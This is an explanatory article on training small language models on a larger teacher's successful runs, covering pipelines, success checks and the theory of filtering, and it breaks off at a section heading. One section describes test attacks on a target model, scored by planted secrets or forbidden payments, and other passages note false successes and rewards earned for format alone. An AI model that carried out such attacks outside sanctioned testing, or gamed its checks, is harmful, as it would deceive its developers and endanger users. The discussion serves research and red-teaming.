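# Training Small Models on a Large Model's Successful Runs

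## The procedure and its vocabulary

Filtered teacher distillation trains a small language model on the recorded successes of a larger one. The larger model, the teacher, attempts a set of tasks, such as solving school arithmetic problems, fixing bugs in a software project, or carrying out test attacks on another model. An automatic success check labels each attempt as a success or a failure, a filter removes the failures, and the smaller model, the student, trains to imitate the remaining attempts. Developers use the method because a small model is cheap to run, and because a small model with no preparation may fail a new task every time, which leaves reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with no success to reinforce.

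The student trains only on attempts that passed. The open question is what it loses as a result and what it wrongly learns.

### From a list of tasks to a trained student

Hugging Face's tutorial *Collecting rollouts with OpenEnv for supervised training* demonstrates the whole procedure on a problem small enough to follow by hand. OpenEnv is a library of environments, which are programs that present a task to a model, accept its actions and return a score. The teacher is gpt-5-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, and the student is Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each task is to add two or three two-digit numbers and submit the sum with a tool call, a command in a fixed format that software can parse.

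The developer first chooses tasks that a program can score. The tutorial's sums come from Reasoning Gym, which Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) describe in *REASONING GYM* as a library of more than 100 task generators, each with its own verifier and difficulty settings. The difficulty of the tasks affects how much data remains after failed runs are discarded. The tutorial keeps it low enough for gpt-5-mini to answer about 90% of the sums correctly. A teacher can fail most of the time on harder tasks. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved OpenAI's o3-mini from easy to hard settings, they recorded a drop of 71.9% on code tasks.

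Next the teacher attempts the tasks. One complete attempt is called a run, a "trajectory" or a "rollout". NVIDIA's documentation page *Rollout Collection* defines a rollout as the complete record of one task attempt, including the request, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, the final response and the score. Developers commonly sample several runs per task. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a recipe for mathematics in which a teacher such as GPT-4 writes M responses to every question (for example, M = 10) and only the correct ones are kept, so the number kept can vary by question. The tutorial uses 300 problems, with one run for each.

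Suppose the teacher's pass rate on a problem, the share of its attempts that succeed, is 30%. The problem drops out of the training data 70% of the time with one run, but less than 3% of the time with ten independent runs.

The environment has given every run a reward, and a one-line filter then keeps only the runs whose reward equals 1.0. Hugging Face expects to keep about 270 of the 300. The filter requires exactly 1.0 because some of the environment's task sets give partial credit for a wrong answer, according to its documentation, OpenEnv's *Reasoning Gym Environment*. The following example traces a single correct run, using the made-up problem 47 + 85.

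| Part of the record | As collected | As the student trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 47 + 85 | 47 + 85 |
| Teacher's action | A call to the answer tool, stored as structured data, with the value 132 | The same call with the same value, written out as text in Qwen3's own format |
| Environment's response | Present | Absent |
| Reward | 1.0 | Absent |

If the teacher had submitted 122, the procedure would have discarded the whole record, including any good work in it. This hardly matters when 90% of runs pass, but it matters a good deal for SWE-smith, a collection of about 25,000 coding-agent runs that John Yang and colleagues released in 2025, because 61% of those runs failed.

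Developers clean the runs after filtering them, though some cleaning, such as the change of format in the table, comes before the filter. Hugging Face advises developers to read a random sample of the surviving runs and look for malformed tool calls, stray text around the number, and habits of the teacher that the student should not copy, such as disclaimers or phrases leaked from the teacher's instructions. Where there are several runs per task, developers also remove near-copies. Zheng Yuan and colleagues, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), looked for solutions that reach the same answer by different calculations. In one of their examples, the answer is 10, and one solution reaches it in two steps of arithmetic while another uses a single combined equation. Both solutions stay because they show the student different methods.

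The student now goes through supervised fine-tuning, further training that raises the probability it assigns to each token (word or word fragment) of the example runs. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the software company JetBrains, write the quantity to be minimised in a form equivalent to this:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}_s} \sum_{t} \sum_{j} \log p_\theta\big(a_{t,j} \mid \tau_{<t},\, a_{t,<j}\big)$$

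Here $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the set of successful runs, $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the teacher's $t$-th action, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that came earlier in the run. The sum covers only the teacher's actions, so the student does not learn to produce the task or the environment's responses, which serve as context. The tutorial can delete the responses because each of its runs ends after one action. In a run of forty steps they have to stay, because the later actions would make no sense without them. Every action in a successful run carries the same weight, whether it helped or not.

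Fine-tuning on the 270 sums takes three passes over the data and about five minutes on one data-centre GPU. Hugging Face says that in a successful run, tested on 50 new problems, correctly formatted answers rise from about 0% to about 68%, and correct sums from about 4% to about 68%. Further down, however, the same tutorial gives format compliance as "near 100%". The initial 0% may also be partly due to truncation, because the test cuts each output off after 64 tokens and Qwen3 models by default reason at some length before they answer. The two final figures match, which suggests that the student got the sum right whenever it used the correct format. It mostly learned the answer format from the teacher, which is Hugging Face's stated goal for this step; mastery of the task is left to reinforcement learning.

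That last stage is optional. The tutorial uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, give the score of attempt $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of that attempt, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards across the whole group of attempts at the prompt. An attempt that does worse than its group gets a negative score, so GRPO learns from failures too. But if all the attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the prompt teaches nothing. An untrained Qwen3-1.7B, which produces essentially no valid tool calls, would be stuck there. Supervised fine-tuning that gets a student past this point is a warm start.

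### What a success check measures

Everything above depends on the check, and checks differ in how much of a run they cover.

The simplest check compares the final answer with a known correct one. It is easy to run and leaves little room for dispute, but it doesn't examine the reasoning. It relies on the assumption, stated in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), that reasoning that leads to a right answer is generally better than reasoning that leads to a wrong one. This assumption is safer for some tasks than for others. A guess is very unlikely to match the sum of three two-digit numbers, but CommonsenseQA, one of the paper's test sets, offers five choices per question, so a random guess passes one time in five. A run that passes without doing the task properly is a false success.

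For code, the usual check is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the finished code and compare its behaviour with what is expected. Tests cover more than a single number does, but they too check only the end state. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post on the work by Slinko and colleagues, includes a run in which the agent fixed the bug and passed the tests. The filter keeps the whole run, even though the agent opened an irrelevant file and, against its instructions, began editing code before reproducing the bug.

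An environment reward is the number returned by the program that runs the task. In the arithmetic example, it is simply the result of comparing the model's answer with the correct one. In other tasks, it might record whether a game was won or whether the right item reached a shopping basket. The reward covers only what the environment's author thought to score. If it can take intermediate values, the developer also has to decide how high it must be for a run to count as successful.

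When a task has no reference answer and no tests, developers use a judge model, a language model that grades the run. In Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment*, a judge grades mathematical proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. A judge can also assess conduct that a final test does not measure. The rubric in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a quarter of the weight to whether a coding agent worked in a sensible order, from running the existing tests and reproducing the error to editing and testing again. But judges make mistakes. Slinko and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label the individual steps of coding runs and compared its labels with their own on 444 steps. Claude identified 28% of the steps they had marked as harmful. Labeling steps is harder than grading a whole run, so the figure may not apply to every judge, but it is a reason not to treat a judge's approval as proof that a run had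 no harmful steps.

A method can also combine a judge with tests. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a judge that reads a coding agent's entire run, writes out its reasoning and then decides whether the agent solved the problem. Its training rewards come from unit-test results. A judge trained this way can replace tests where none exist, though it has presumably also learned to approve incorrect solutions that pass weak tests.

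### Success in a test attack

Developers attack their own models to find inputs that make a model break its rules before someone else finds them. When the teacher's task is such an attack, the environment contains a second model, the target, and the run consists of everything the attacker and the target send each other. The attack succeeds if the target does something its developer meant to prevent.

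A program can sometimes check whether an attack succeeded. The developer plants a secret string in the target's instructions and searches the output for it, or watches for a forbidden tool call, such as a payment to an account that only the attacker mentioned. More often the forbidden output is text, such as working instructions for a crime, and a judge model has to assess whether the target supplied it or only appeared to comply.

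Whether an attack succeeds depends on the target model as well as the attacker, whereas a sum is right or wrong regardless of who checks it. An attack that works on one target can fail on its successor, and because targets usually sample their replies at random, it can also fail on a second try against the same target. Filtering for successful attacks therefore selects those that exploit the weaknesses of one particular target and the errors of one particular judge.

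### Where the method came from

Training agents to imitate their best attempts predates language-model agents. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) cites earlier reinforcement learning work that imitated the best-performing runs or gave better runs more weight. In *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018), for example, the agent stores past play and imitates a past action only if the episode turned out better than the agent had predicted. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that had once stumbled on a key quickly learned to fetch it again, which opened the way to the next reward. Kumar and colleagues instead labelled every run with the return it had earned, trained a policy on all the runs, and then gave the trained policy a high return as its target.

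Zelikman and colleagues applied the filter to written reasoning in 2022. Their model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, wrote out its reasoning as it answered questions. They kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the loop, using the improved model to generate new attempts. They cite expert iteration as inspiration, a 2017 method in which an apprentice learns from a slower expert and then takes the expert's place. They also found that, under this filter, a problem the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, so improvement stops. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer, had it work backwards to the reasoning, and then deleted the hint from the training example.

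Two 2023 papers gave this family of methods its current names. Yuan and colleagues introduced "rejection sampling fine-tuning" for mathematics, sampling solutions from the models themselves. Hanze Dong and colleagues proposed *RAFT* (2023), or "reward ranked fine-tuning", which ranks samples by a reward function and trains on the best. They stressed that generating the data and training on it are separate operations, so the data can come from different sources. A stronger model can therefore supply the samples. By 2025 several groups, including SWE-smith's, were training coding agents on filtered runs. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) revives the older idea of self-imitation for language-model agents, but warns that it can leave an agent's behaviour with too little variety.

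### One name for two methods

Because of this history, papers use the same term for different procedures. Slinko and colleagues use "rejection sampling fine-tuning" to mean that a strong teacher produces the runs and a weaker student trains on those that pass. They credit the term to Yuan and colleagues, whose models generated their own samples. Xiong and colleagues credit the same paper for the term but treat it as another name for RAFT, with samples from "a reference model (e.g., the current model)", and in their experiments the model learns from its own samples. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* had already defined "rejection fine-tuning" with GPT-4 as the teacher a year before the JetBrains paper. The abbreviation RFT is even more ambiguous because it also fits "reinforced fine-tuning", the phrase in the subtitle of *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*.

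Filtered teacher distillation is supervised fine-tuning of a student on a teacher's successful runs. Self-sampled rejection fine-tuning is the fine-tuning of a model on its own successful attempts, usually over several rounds. Training a model on its own successes selects among behaviors it could already produce, whereas a student trained on a teacher's successes may be copying steps it would never have produced, in a style that is not its own. Readers who miss this difference can easily take a result about one method as evidence about the other. In reinforcement learning terms, the teacher's runs are off-policy data, because they come from a model other than the one being trained, while a model's fresh samples of its own are on-policy. Xiong and colleagues point out that a model that takes several training steps on one batch of its own samples is soon learning from an older version of itself,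 so the data quickly stops being strictly on-policy.

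## What filtering for success does in theory

Training raises the probability of whatever runs the student receives. The loss contains no term for success, so the filter affects the result only by selecting those runs. To find out what the student learns, it helps to write down the distribution of the runs that pass the filter and work out how well a model that matched it would do.

### The distribution that the student fits

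Take a single task. Let $q(\tau)$ be the probability that the teacher produces the run $\tau$, let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if the run passes the success check and 0 if it fails, and let $P$ be the teacher's pass rate. The surviving runs have the distribution

$$q^+(\tau)=\frac{q(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{P},\qquad P=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

Filtering gives failed runs probability zero, and dividing by $P$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The successful runs stay in the same proportions to each other. If the teacher solves a problem by algebra in 30% of its attempts, by trial and error in 10%, and fails otherwise, three quarters of the remaining runs use algebra. This includes false successes, because $R$ is also 1 for them.

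Fine-tuning pulls the student towards this distribution. The average log-probability that the student gives to the surviving runs splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^+}[\log p_\theta(\tau)] = -H(q^+) - \mathrm{KL}(q^+\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H$ depends only on the data. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. Since training can't change the entropy, it can raise the total only by shrinking the mismatch. (The probability of a run also includes the environment's responses, but these don't depend on the student's parameters, so training on the teacher's actions alone is equivalent.) *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) also describes the objective as a cross-entropy between the student and the reward-weighted data.

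How much of the mismatch comes from the filter? A little algebra gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^+\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q^+}\!\left[\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)}\right]+\log\frac1P .$$

The filter contributes only the last term. With natural logarithms, that term is 0.105 for a teacher that passes 90% of the time and 2.3 for one that passes 10% of the time. The other term measures how much the student differs from the unfiltered teacher, and it can be far larger. If the student gives each token of a 200-token run half the probability the teacher does, this term is about 139. Most of the training therefore goes into learning how the teacher generally writes and acts. This is consistent with Hugging Face's arithmetic tutorial, where the student mainly learned an answer format.

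The filter's small term can still be hard to learn. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies the policy that results from imitating successes, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action. At each point in a run, the filtered policy multiplies each action's old probability by the chance of success after that action, then divides by the average chance of success at that point. To match it exactly, a student has to distinguish the next tokens that lead to success from those that don't. For the sum 47 + 85, it has to give no probability to the wrong answer 122, which requires having the right answer. A student can memorise the answers to the training problems, so fitting $q^+$ on those tasks does not guarantee that it learns the more general method it needs for new problems.

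### A floor under the student's pass rate

What the developer wants is a high pass rate for the student, $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect this quantity to fine-tuning through an older result from reinforcement learning. They first rewrite the student's pass rate as an average over the teacher's runs:

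$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,R(\tau)$$

The fraction compares the two models' probabilities of producing the same run. For any positive number, $x \ge 1+\log x$, with equality only at $x=1$. Putting the fraction in place of $x$ gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\sum_\tau q(\tau)R(\tau)\left[1+\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right]\;=\;P\;\mathbb{E}_{q^+}[\log p_\theta(\tau)]+\text{constant}.$$

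The constant does not depend on the student, and the expectation is the fine-tuning objective. So whenever fine-tuning raises its own objective, it also raises a floor below which the student's pass rate on that task can't fall. (The derivation needs the teacher to be able to produce every run that the student can. Where the student has successes of its own that the teacher would never produce, the floor still holds, but it gives the student no credit for them.)

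The trouble is the distance between the floor and the actual pass rate. With the constant written out, the floor is

$$P\left(1+\log\frac1P-\mathrm{KL}(q^+\,\|\,p_\theta)\right).$$

If the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, the bound is tight because the floor and the student's pass rate both equal $P$. The bound loosens as training moves the student towards the filtered distribution, because the ratio $x$ moves away from 1 and the gap between $x$ and $1+\log x$ widens. The gap is 0.31 at $x=2$ and 6.7 at $x=10$. For example, if the teacher passes 10% of the time on a task where the text alone decides the outcome, a student that fits the filtered distribution perfectly passes every time, but the floor is only 33%.

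Qin and Springenberg begin their analysis with the student equal to the reference policy that produced the data. In filtered teacher distillation, the student is a different and smaller model, so the bound is loose before training starts. In the 200-token example, with a teacher that passes 90% of the time, the floor on the student's pass rate is about −124, which is uninformative because a pass rate can't be negative. The floor becomes positive only when the mismatch over the whole run falls below 1.1, or about 0.0055 per token. The bound is a good reason to think that imitating successes and maximising success are related goals, but it is hard to see how a developer could get a usable guarantee from it for a small student and a long run.

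### When chance helps decide the outcome

Perfect imitation of successes need not lead to perfect success. Suppose an agent has a safe action that succeeds 80% of the time and a risky one that succeeds 40% of the time, and the teacher picks each half the time. Its pass rate is 60%. Out of 100 runs, the filter keeps 40 successes with the safe action and 20 with the risky one. A student that matches these runs picks the safe action two thirds of the time and succeeds in

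$$\tfrac23\times 0.8+\tfrac13\times 0.4=66.7\%$$

of its runs. The best policy always plays safe and succeeds 80% of the time.

The developer can sample new runs from the student and filter again. The safe action accounts for 80% of the new successes, and a student trained on them succeeds 72% of the time. The next two rounds raise the success rate to 75.6% and then 77.6%. The odds of choosing the safe action double each round because it succeeds twice as often, and six rounds bring the student within one percentage point of the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of problems, repeating this process exactly leads to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. An action that starts at zero probability stays there no matter how many rounds follow.

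In a one-step problem like this, Russo's exact formula gives the relative gain from one round as the square of the ratio between the standard deviation of the actions' success rates and their mean. Here that is $(0.2/0.6)^2=1/9$, so the success rate rises by one ninth of 60%, or 6.7 points. Filtering does next to nothing when the success rates differ little relative to their mean. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the better action.

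He also proves that exact imitation of successes never makes a policy worse than the one that produced the data. In theory, then, a model trained on its own successes can't get worse. In distillation the data comes from the teacher, so the proof guarantees only that a student that fits the filtered distribution perfectly does at least as well as the teacher. The guarantee doesn't cover how the student compares with itself before training, and a small student may not fit the distribution well.

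When the model's text alone decides the outcome, as with the final answer to a sum, the check gives the same result every time, so a run that passed once would pass again. A student that fitted the filtered distribution exactly would therefore succeed on every attempt after a single round. It may still fail if something outside the model varies between attempts, such as when a website times out, a test gives inconsistent results, or the target of a test attack samples a different reply. Russo explains that filtering then selects for lucky responses from the environment as well as good actions, and the student can imitate only the actions.

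### What the discarded runs would have added

After one round, the student in the example still takes the risky action a third of the time, and nothing in the kept runs shows that this is a mistake. A different teacher that picked the safe action two thirds of the time, in an environment where both actions succeed 60% of the time, would have the same distribution of successes and the same 60% pass rate. The kept runs alone therefore don't show whether the safe action appears more often because it works better or because the teacher picked it more often. The discarded failures would distinguish the two cases, as would a record of how often the teacher picked each action.

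Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted variant, iw-SFT, relies on that record. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^+}\!\left[\frac{\tilde p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,\log p_\theta(\tau)\right],$$

where $\tilde p$ is a slightly outdated copy of the student. Successful runs that the student now favours more than the teacher did get extra weight. In the example, the student picks the safe action two thirds of the time after the first round, so the weights are 4/3 for safe runs and 2/3 for risky ones. Refitting to the weighted data gives 80% safe actions and a success rate of 72%, the same as a second round of sampling, with no new runs. As $\tilde p$ approaches the current student, the bound from the previous derivation becomes tight.

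The weights are also the method's weakness, because small differences multiply. As Le Roux and colleagues point out for importance sampling in general, a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the student's probability is 5% higher than the teacher's at each of 200 tokens, the run's weight is about 17,000. A few such runs would dominate training. Qin and Springenberg therefore limit the ratios, which keeps the student closer to the data but loosens the bound somewhat. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds a similar problem with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a method that weights the training by token probabilities. Dynamic Fine-Tuning has a provably tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning, but nothing ties the student to the reference distribution, and the paper attributes unstable training to the resulting drift.

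A more basic problem with a commercial teacher is that the developer usually can't see $q(\tau)$ at all. Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 curated reasoning traces from a teacher they identify as Google's Gemini Flash. They had no access to the teacher's parameters, so they used the student's starting point in the teacher's place. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the weighted version scored 66.7%, against 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of three problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 64.1% against 60.6%. The weights therefore measured how far the student had moved from its own start instead of how far it was from the teacher, so the gains are evidence for the recipe more than for the theory behind it.

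Training on the failures too, with the sign reversed, can eventually damage the student, as Le Roux and colleagues show. The log-probability of a successful run can't rise above zero, but that of a failed run can fall without limit, so the student can keep improving its objective by pushing a single failed run towards probability zero. Dropping the failures avoids this damage, but in their account it wastes the computation spent on those runs and keeps the student closer to the policy that generated the data. Their own method keeps the usual update for successes and multiplies each failure's update by the ratio of the student's probability for that run to the teacher's, capped at 1. A failed run that the student would almost never produce therefore has almost no influence.

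### The student's own successes and the teacher's

So far the argument has treated the source of the runs as a detail. It matters a great deal for the direction of training. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises some quantity fastest. When the model being trained produced the runs itself, Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the average fine-tuning gradient over its successes has a simple meaning:

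$$\nabla\log J=\frac{\nabla J}{J}=\sum_\tau\frac{p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)}{J}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta^+}\!\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

The middle step uses $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta$. The left side is the gradient of the logarithm of the model's pass rate. The right side is the average gradient over the model's own successful runs, where $p_\theta^+$ is the model's own distribution after filtering. $\nabla J$ is the policy gradient, the direction that basic reinforcement learning follows. Self-sampled rejection fine-tuning on one task therefore takes a policy-gradient step divided by the pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity and builds a training method on it, and *RL2ML* (2026) takes the identity as a starting point.

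With teacher runs, the weights in the sum become $q(\tau)R(\tau)/P$. Following the average gradient then reduces the mismatch between the student and the teacher's successful runs. This gradient equals the gradient of the student's log pass rate only if the teacher's and student's successful runs have the same distribution.

Training on a teacher's successes can lower a student's pass rate even when training on the student's own successes would raise it. In a small example, a student chooses among three answers to a problem. Answer A is correct and written the teacher's way, B is correct and written the student's way, and C is wrong. The student gives them probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, so its pass rate is 70%. It computes these probabilities from three adjustable scores, as a language model does for its next token. The teacher always writes A. One training step on A, with a learning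 rate of 0.1, raises the probability of A but lowers that of B by more, and the pass rate falls to 69.8%. The same step on the student's own successes raises the pass rate to 71.1%. With enough training on A, the student will always write A and so always pass. But if it stops partway, or can't fully learn the teacher's method, it may end up with a lower pass rate than it started with.

One large advantage of teacher runs, however, is that they provide a gradient even on tasks the student never solves, which is why they are used as a warm start. Davis and Recht write that no refinement of the policy gradient can help if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

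Sampling from the student produces only what the model could already do, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) agree in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it creates no new information. They attribute the advantage of online training to problems where checking an answer is simpler than producing one. A simple checker is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among models that are optimal for such a checker, which takes less data. Their argument concerns checkers learned from preference data, so it applies only in part when a unit test or an answer key is available and no checker has to be learned.

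### Easy tasks supply most of the examples

The identity above is for one task, but a training set contains many. Suppose the teacher makes ten attempts at each of two tasks, with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The filter keeps about nine runs from the easy task and one from the hard task, so the easy task supplies about 90% of the examples. The pooled loss therefore weights each task by the teacher's pass rate on it. The student may already be able to do the tasks that are easy for the teacher. It would then get most of its examples on those tasks and few on the tasks where it most needs help.

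When a model is trained on its own runs, a task with pass rate $J$ contributes successes to the pool in proportion to $J$, which cancels the division by $J$ in the identity. Pooled successes therefore give the plain policy gradient, and the logarithm appears only if the developer averages within each task first. The following table gives the weight each approach puts on improving a task's pass rate. The GRPO row follows Davis and Recht's idealised version, which assumes unlimited samples.

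| Training on the model's own runs | Weight at a pass rate of 0.9 | Weight at a pass rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All successes in one pool | 1 | 1 |
| Successes averaged within each task | 1.1 | 10 |
| GRPO, idealised | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Averaging within tasks favours hard tasks only when they have successes to average. With ten attempts at a pass rate of 0.1, there is a 35% chance that every attempt fails and the task drops out for that round. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with a limited number of samples, this averaging optimises a truncated version of the log pass rate. With ten samples, the weight on the hard task is 6.5 instead of 10. Davis and Recht describe getting the full logarithm by sampling each task until it has a fixed number of successes. For ten successes, this takes about 11 attempts on the easy task and 100 on the hard one. A developer can sample a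 teacher in the same way, paying the teacher's price for each attempt.

Researchers disagree somewhat on whether the weighting matters. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain pass rate, because a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum under either, with all its probability on correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports better results than GRPO in every setting tested, and attributes them to the extra weight on hard tasks. Davis and Recht's argument seems weaker for a small student, because if it lacks the capacity to master every task, the weights help determine which ones it masters.

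### Slips that add up over a long run

In a task with many steps, a mistake can also change everything that follows. A coding agent that edits the wrong file then has to work with a project in a state that may never appear in the teacher's successful runs. Suppose a student makes a mistake at 1% of its steps. Over 50 steps, the chance of a run with no mistakes is $0.99^{50}$, or 60.5%. If the student repairs half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps cause lasting damage, and 77.8% of runs finish without any. Both figures hold only if mistakes are independent. In practice, one mistake may make another more likely, because it leaves the student in an unfamiliar situation.

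Ross and Bagnell's classic 2010 analysis of this problem considers a learner that disagrees with an expert at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. In the worst case, the first disagreement puts the learner in a situation it has never seen, and it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step. Because one mistake can spoil the rest of the run, the total extra loss can grow with the square of the run's length $T$, and their bound is $T^2\varepsilon$. For 50 steps and a 1% error rate, that is 25, half of the maximum possible loss of 50. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed that the growth can be linear if the expert labels the situations that the learner itself reaches, provided that recovering from a single mistake adds little loss.

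The square arises because the bound adds up penalties from every step. When only the final result counts, a run can fail only once, so the student's pass rate is at most $T\varepsilon$ below the expert's, or 50 percentage points in the example.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) questions how much length matters in the first place. It considers a learner that minimises the log loss, as supervised fine-tuning does, and an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation. If the learner picks its policy from a set $\Pi$ after seeing $n$ expert runs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

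$$D_H^2\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $D_H$, the Hellinger distance, measures how much the learner's whole runs differ from the expert's. The length of the run does not appear. This is compatible with the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. The newer result limits the error over the whole run, so for the same number of examples the error rate per step has to be smaller when runs are longer. It does require that the set $\Pi$ contain a policy that matches the expert. A small student may have no such policy within its reach, and a teacher that samples its tokens at random is not the deterministic expert of this guarantee.

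Filtering for success removes the runs in which the teacher slipped and did not recover. If a teacher slips at 1% of steps, repairs half of its slips, and fails whenever a slip goes unrepaired, then 39.5% of its 50-step runs contain a slip before filtering and 22.3% do afterward. The student therefore sees slips less often than the teacher made them, and every slip it sees was repaired. It can still learn from these recoveries, but their number depends on how often the teacher slips, and a near-perfect teacher would supply almost none.

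### Relabelling runs by what they achieved

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) gives the most direct theoretical warning about imitating success. It studies a method that uses failed runs as well as successful ones. An agent attempts many tasks, and the method relabels each run with what it achieved. If a robot was sent to the left-hand door but reached the right-hand one, its run becomes an example of how to reach the right-hand door. The agent then learns to imitate the runs, given their new labels. In a problem with one decision and two equally common tasks, this lowered the reward by about 13% compared with the policies the agent started with.

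Eysenbach and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the update into an averaging step and an improvement step. The averaging step merges the agent's behaviour on all tasks into a single policy, because a run labelled with one outcome may come from an attempt at any task. The improvement step then raises the probability of actions that tend to achieve the labelled outcome. This always helps, but the averaging step can lower performance by more than the improvement step raises it.

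For example, an agent might have two actions to choose from. In task 1, the first action always works and the second works half the time, and in task 2 the reverse is true. An agent that picks the better action 90% of the time on each task succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Averaging its action probabilities over the two tasks turns its 90–10 preference into 50–50. Reweighting by success then raises the probability of choosing the better action to two thirds, which gives a success rate of only 83.3%. If the agent had kept the tasks separate, the same reweighting would have raised its success rate to 97.4%.

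Larger models and more data do not fix this, because the problem is the distribution that the method fits. Repeating the procedure can make the policy worse each time. How much this matters depends on the tasks. On a standard set of goal-reaching problems, a corrected version that undoes the averaging had a median advantage of only 3%. The advantage rose to 149% when the researchers skewed the distribution of actions, and to 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals.

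Plain success filtering includes only the improvement step. The developer keeps a teacher's run only if it passes, and only for the task the teacher was attempting, so every success for task 1 comes from an attempt at task 1. Eysenbach and colleagues likewise note that if the agent collects data while pursuing a single outcome, the averaging disappears, and repeated exact updates lead to the best policy for that outcome. Their 13% drop is therefore not evidence against filtered teacher distillation as such.

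The averaging can return if a developer reuses failed runs by relabelling them as successes at a different task. In a test attack, the teacher might fail to extract a secret string but cause a forbidden payment, and the developer might label the run a successful payment attack. The averaging can also return if the student's prompt leaves out details that told the teacher which task it was doing. The student then has to learn one response to a mixture of tasks, even though every run in its training data succeeded.

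## Small models and laboratory pipelines built this way

The most practical reason to train on a teacher's successes is that a small student may have none of its own.

### The arithmetic of a warm start

Suppose a student succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO gives it eight attempts at each prompt. The chance that a group of eight contains a success is

$$1-(1-0.001)^8\approx 0.8\%.$$

The student makes 512 attempts in a batch of 64 such prompts, and 60% of batches contain no success. With a pass/fail reward, the student learns nothing from those batches. At a pass rate of 20%, each group has an 83% chance of containing a success, so about 53 of the 64 groups do. Almost all of those groups also contain a failure, which GRPO needs for comparison. Without a warm start, the weaker student would need about 1,800 attempts at each prompt to reach the same 83%.

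The chance rises fastest at low pass rates, from 7.7% at a pass rate of 1% to 34% at 5%. A warm start therefore only has to lift the student's pass rate from almost nothing to a few percent, and reinforcement learning can raise it from there.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains agents to reason with the help of a logic solver and uses the same formula for the teacher. The teacher can't supply a warm start for a problem it never solves.

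Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a practitioner's account of a student whose reward was stuck at zero. The student was a search agent with 4 billion parameters, which answers questions by querying a search engine. At first its queries were malformed, so every run failed the format check in the same way. After fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed runs, some attempts passed and others failed, and reinforcement learning could begin with the same reward function. However, "well-formed" describes the runs' format, not whether they succeeded, so the episode supports warm starts in general more than filtering for success. *MemRetriever* (2026), which trains a model to search a long-term memory, gives the same reason for its warm start: reinforcement learning needs complete runs that software can parse and grade.

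A flat reward can have other causes. In Verma's first run, the task was far too hard for the model, and the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. Starting with an easier task fixed this. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, a 256-token limit cut off every attempt before the answer, and raising the limit solved the problem. A developer can also give partial credit, but Verma warns that a model may then earn points for correct formatting while its accuracy stays at zero. A model can also learn without succeeding at every step. One 32-billion-parameter model received no reward on roughly 70% of its training steps and still learned from the others, though Verma had nearly stopped the run.

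### Small agents trained on a few thousand runs or fewer

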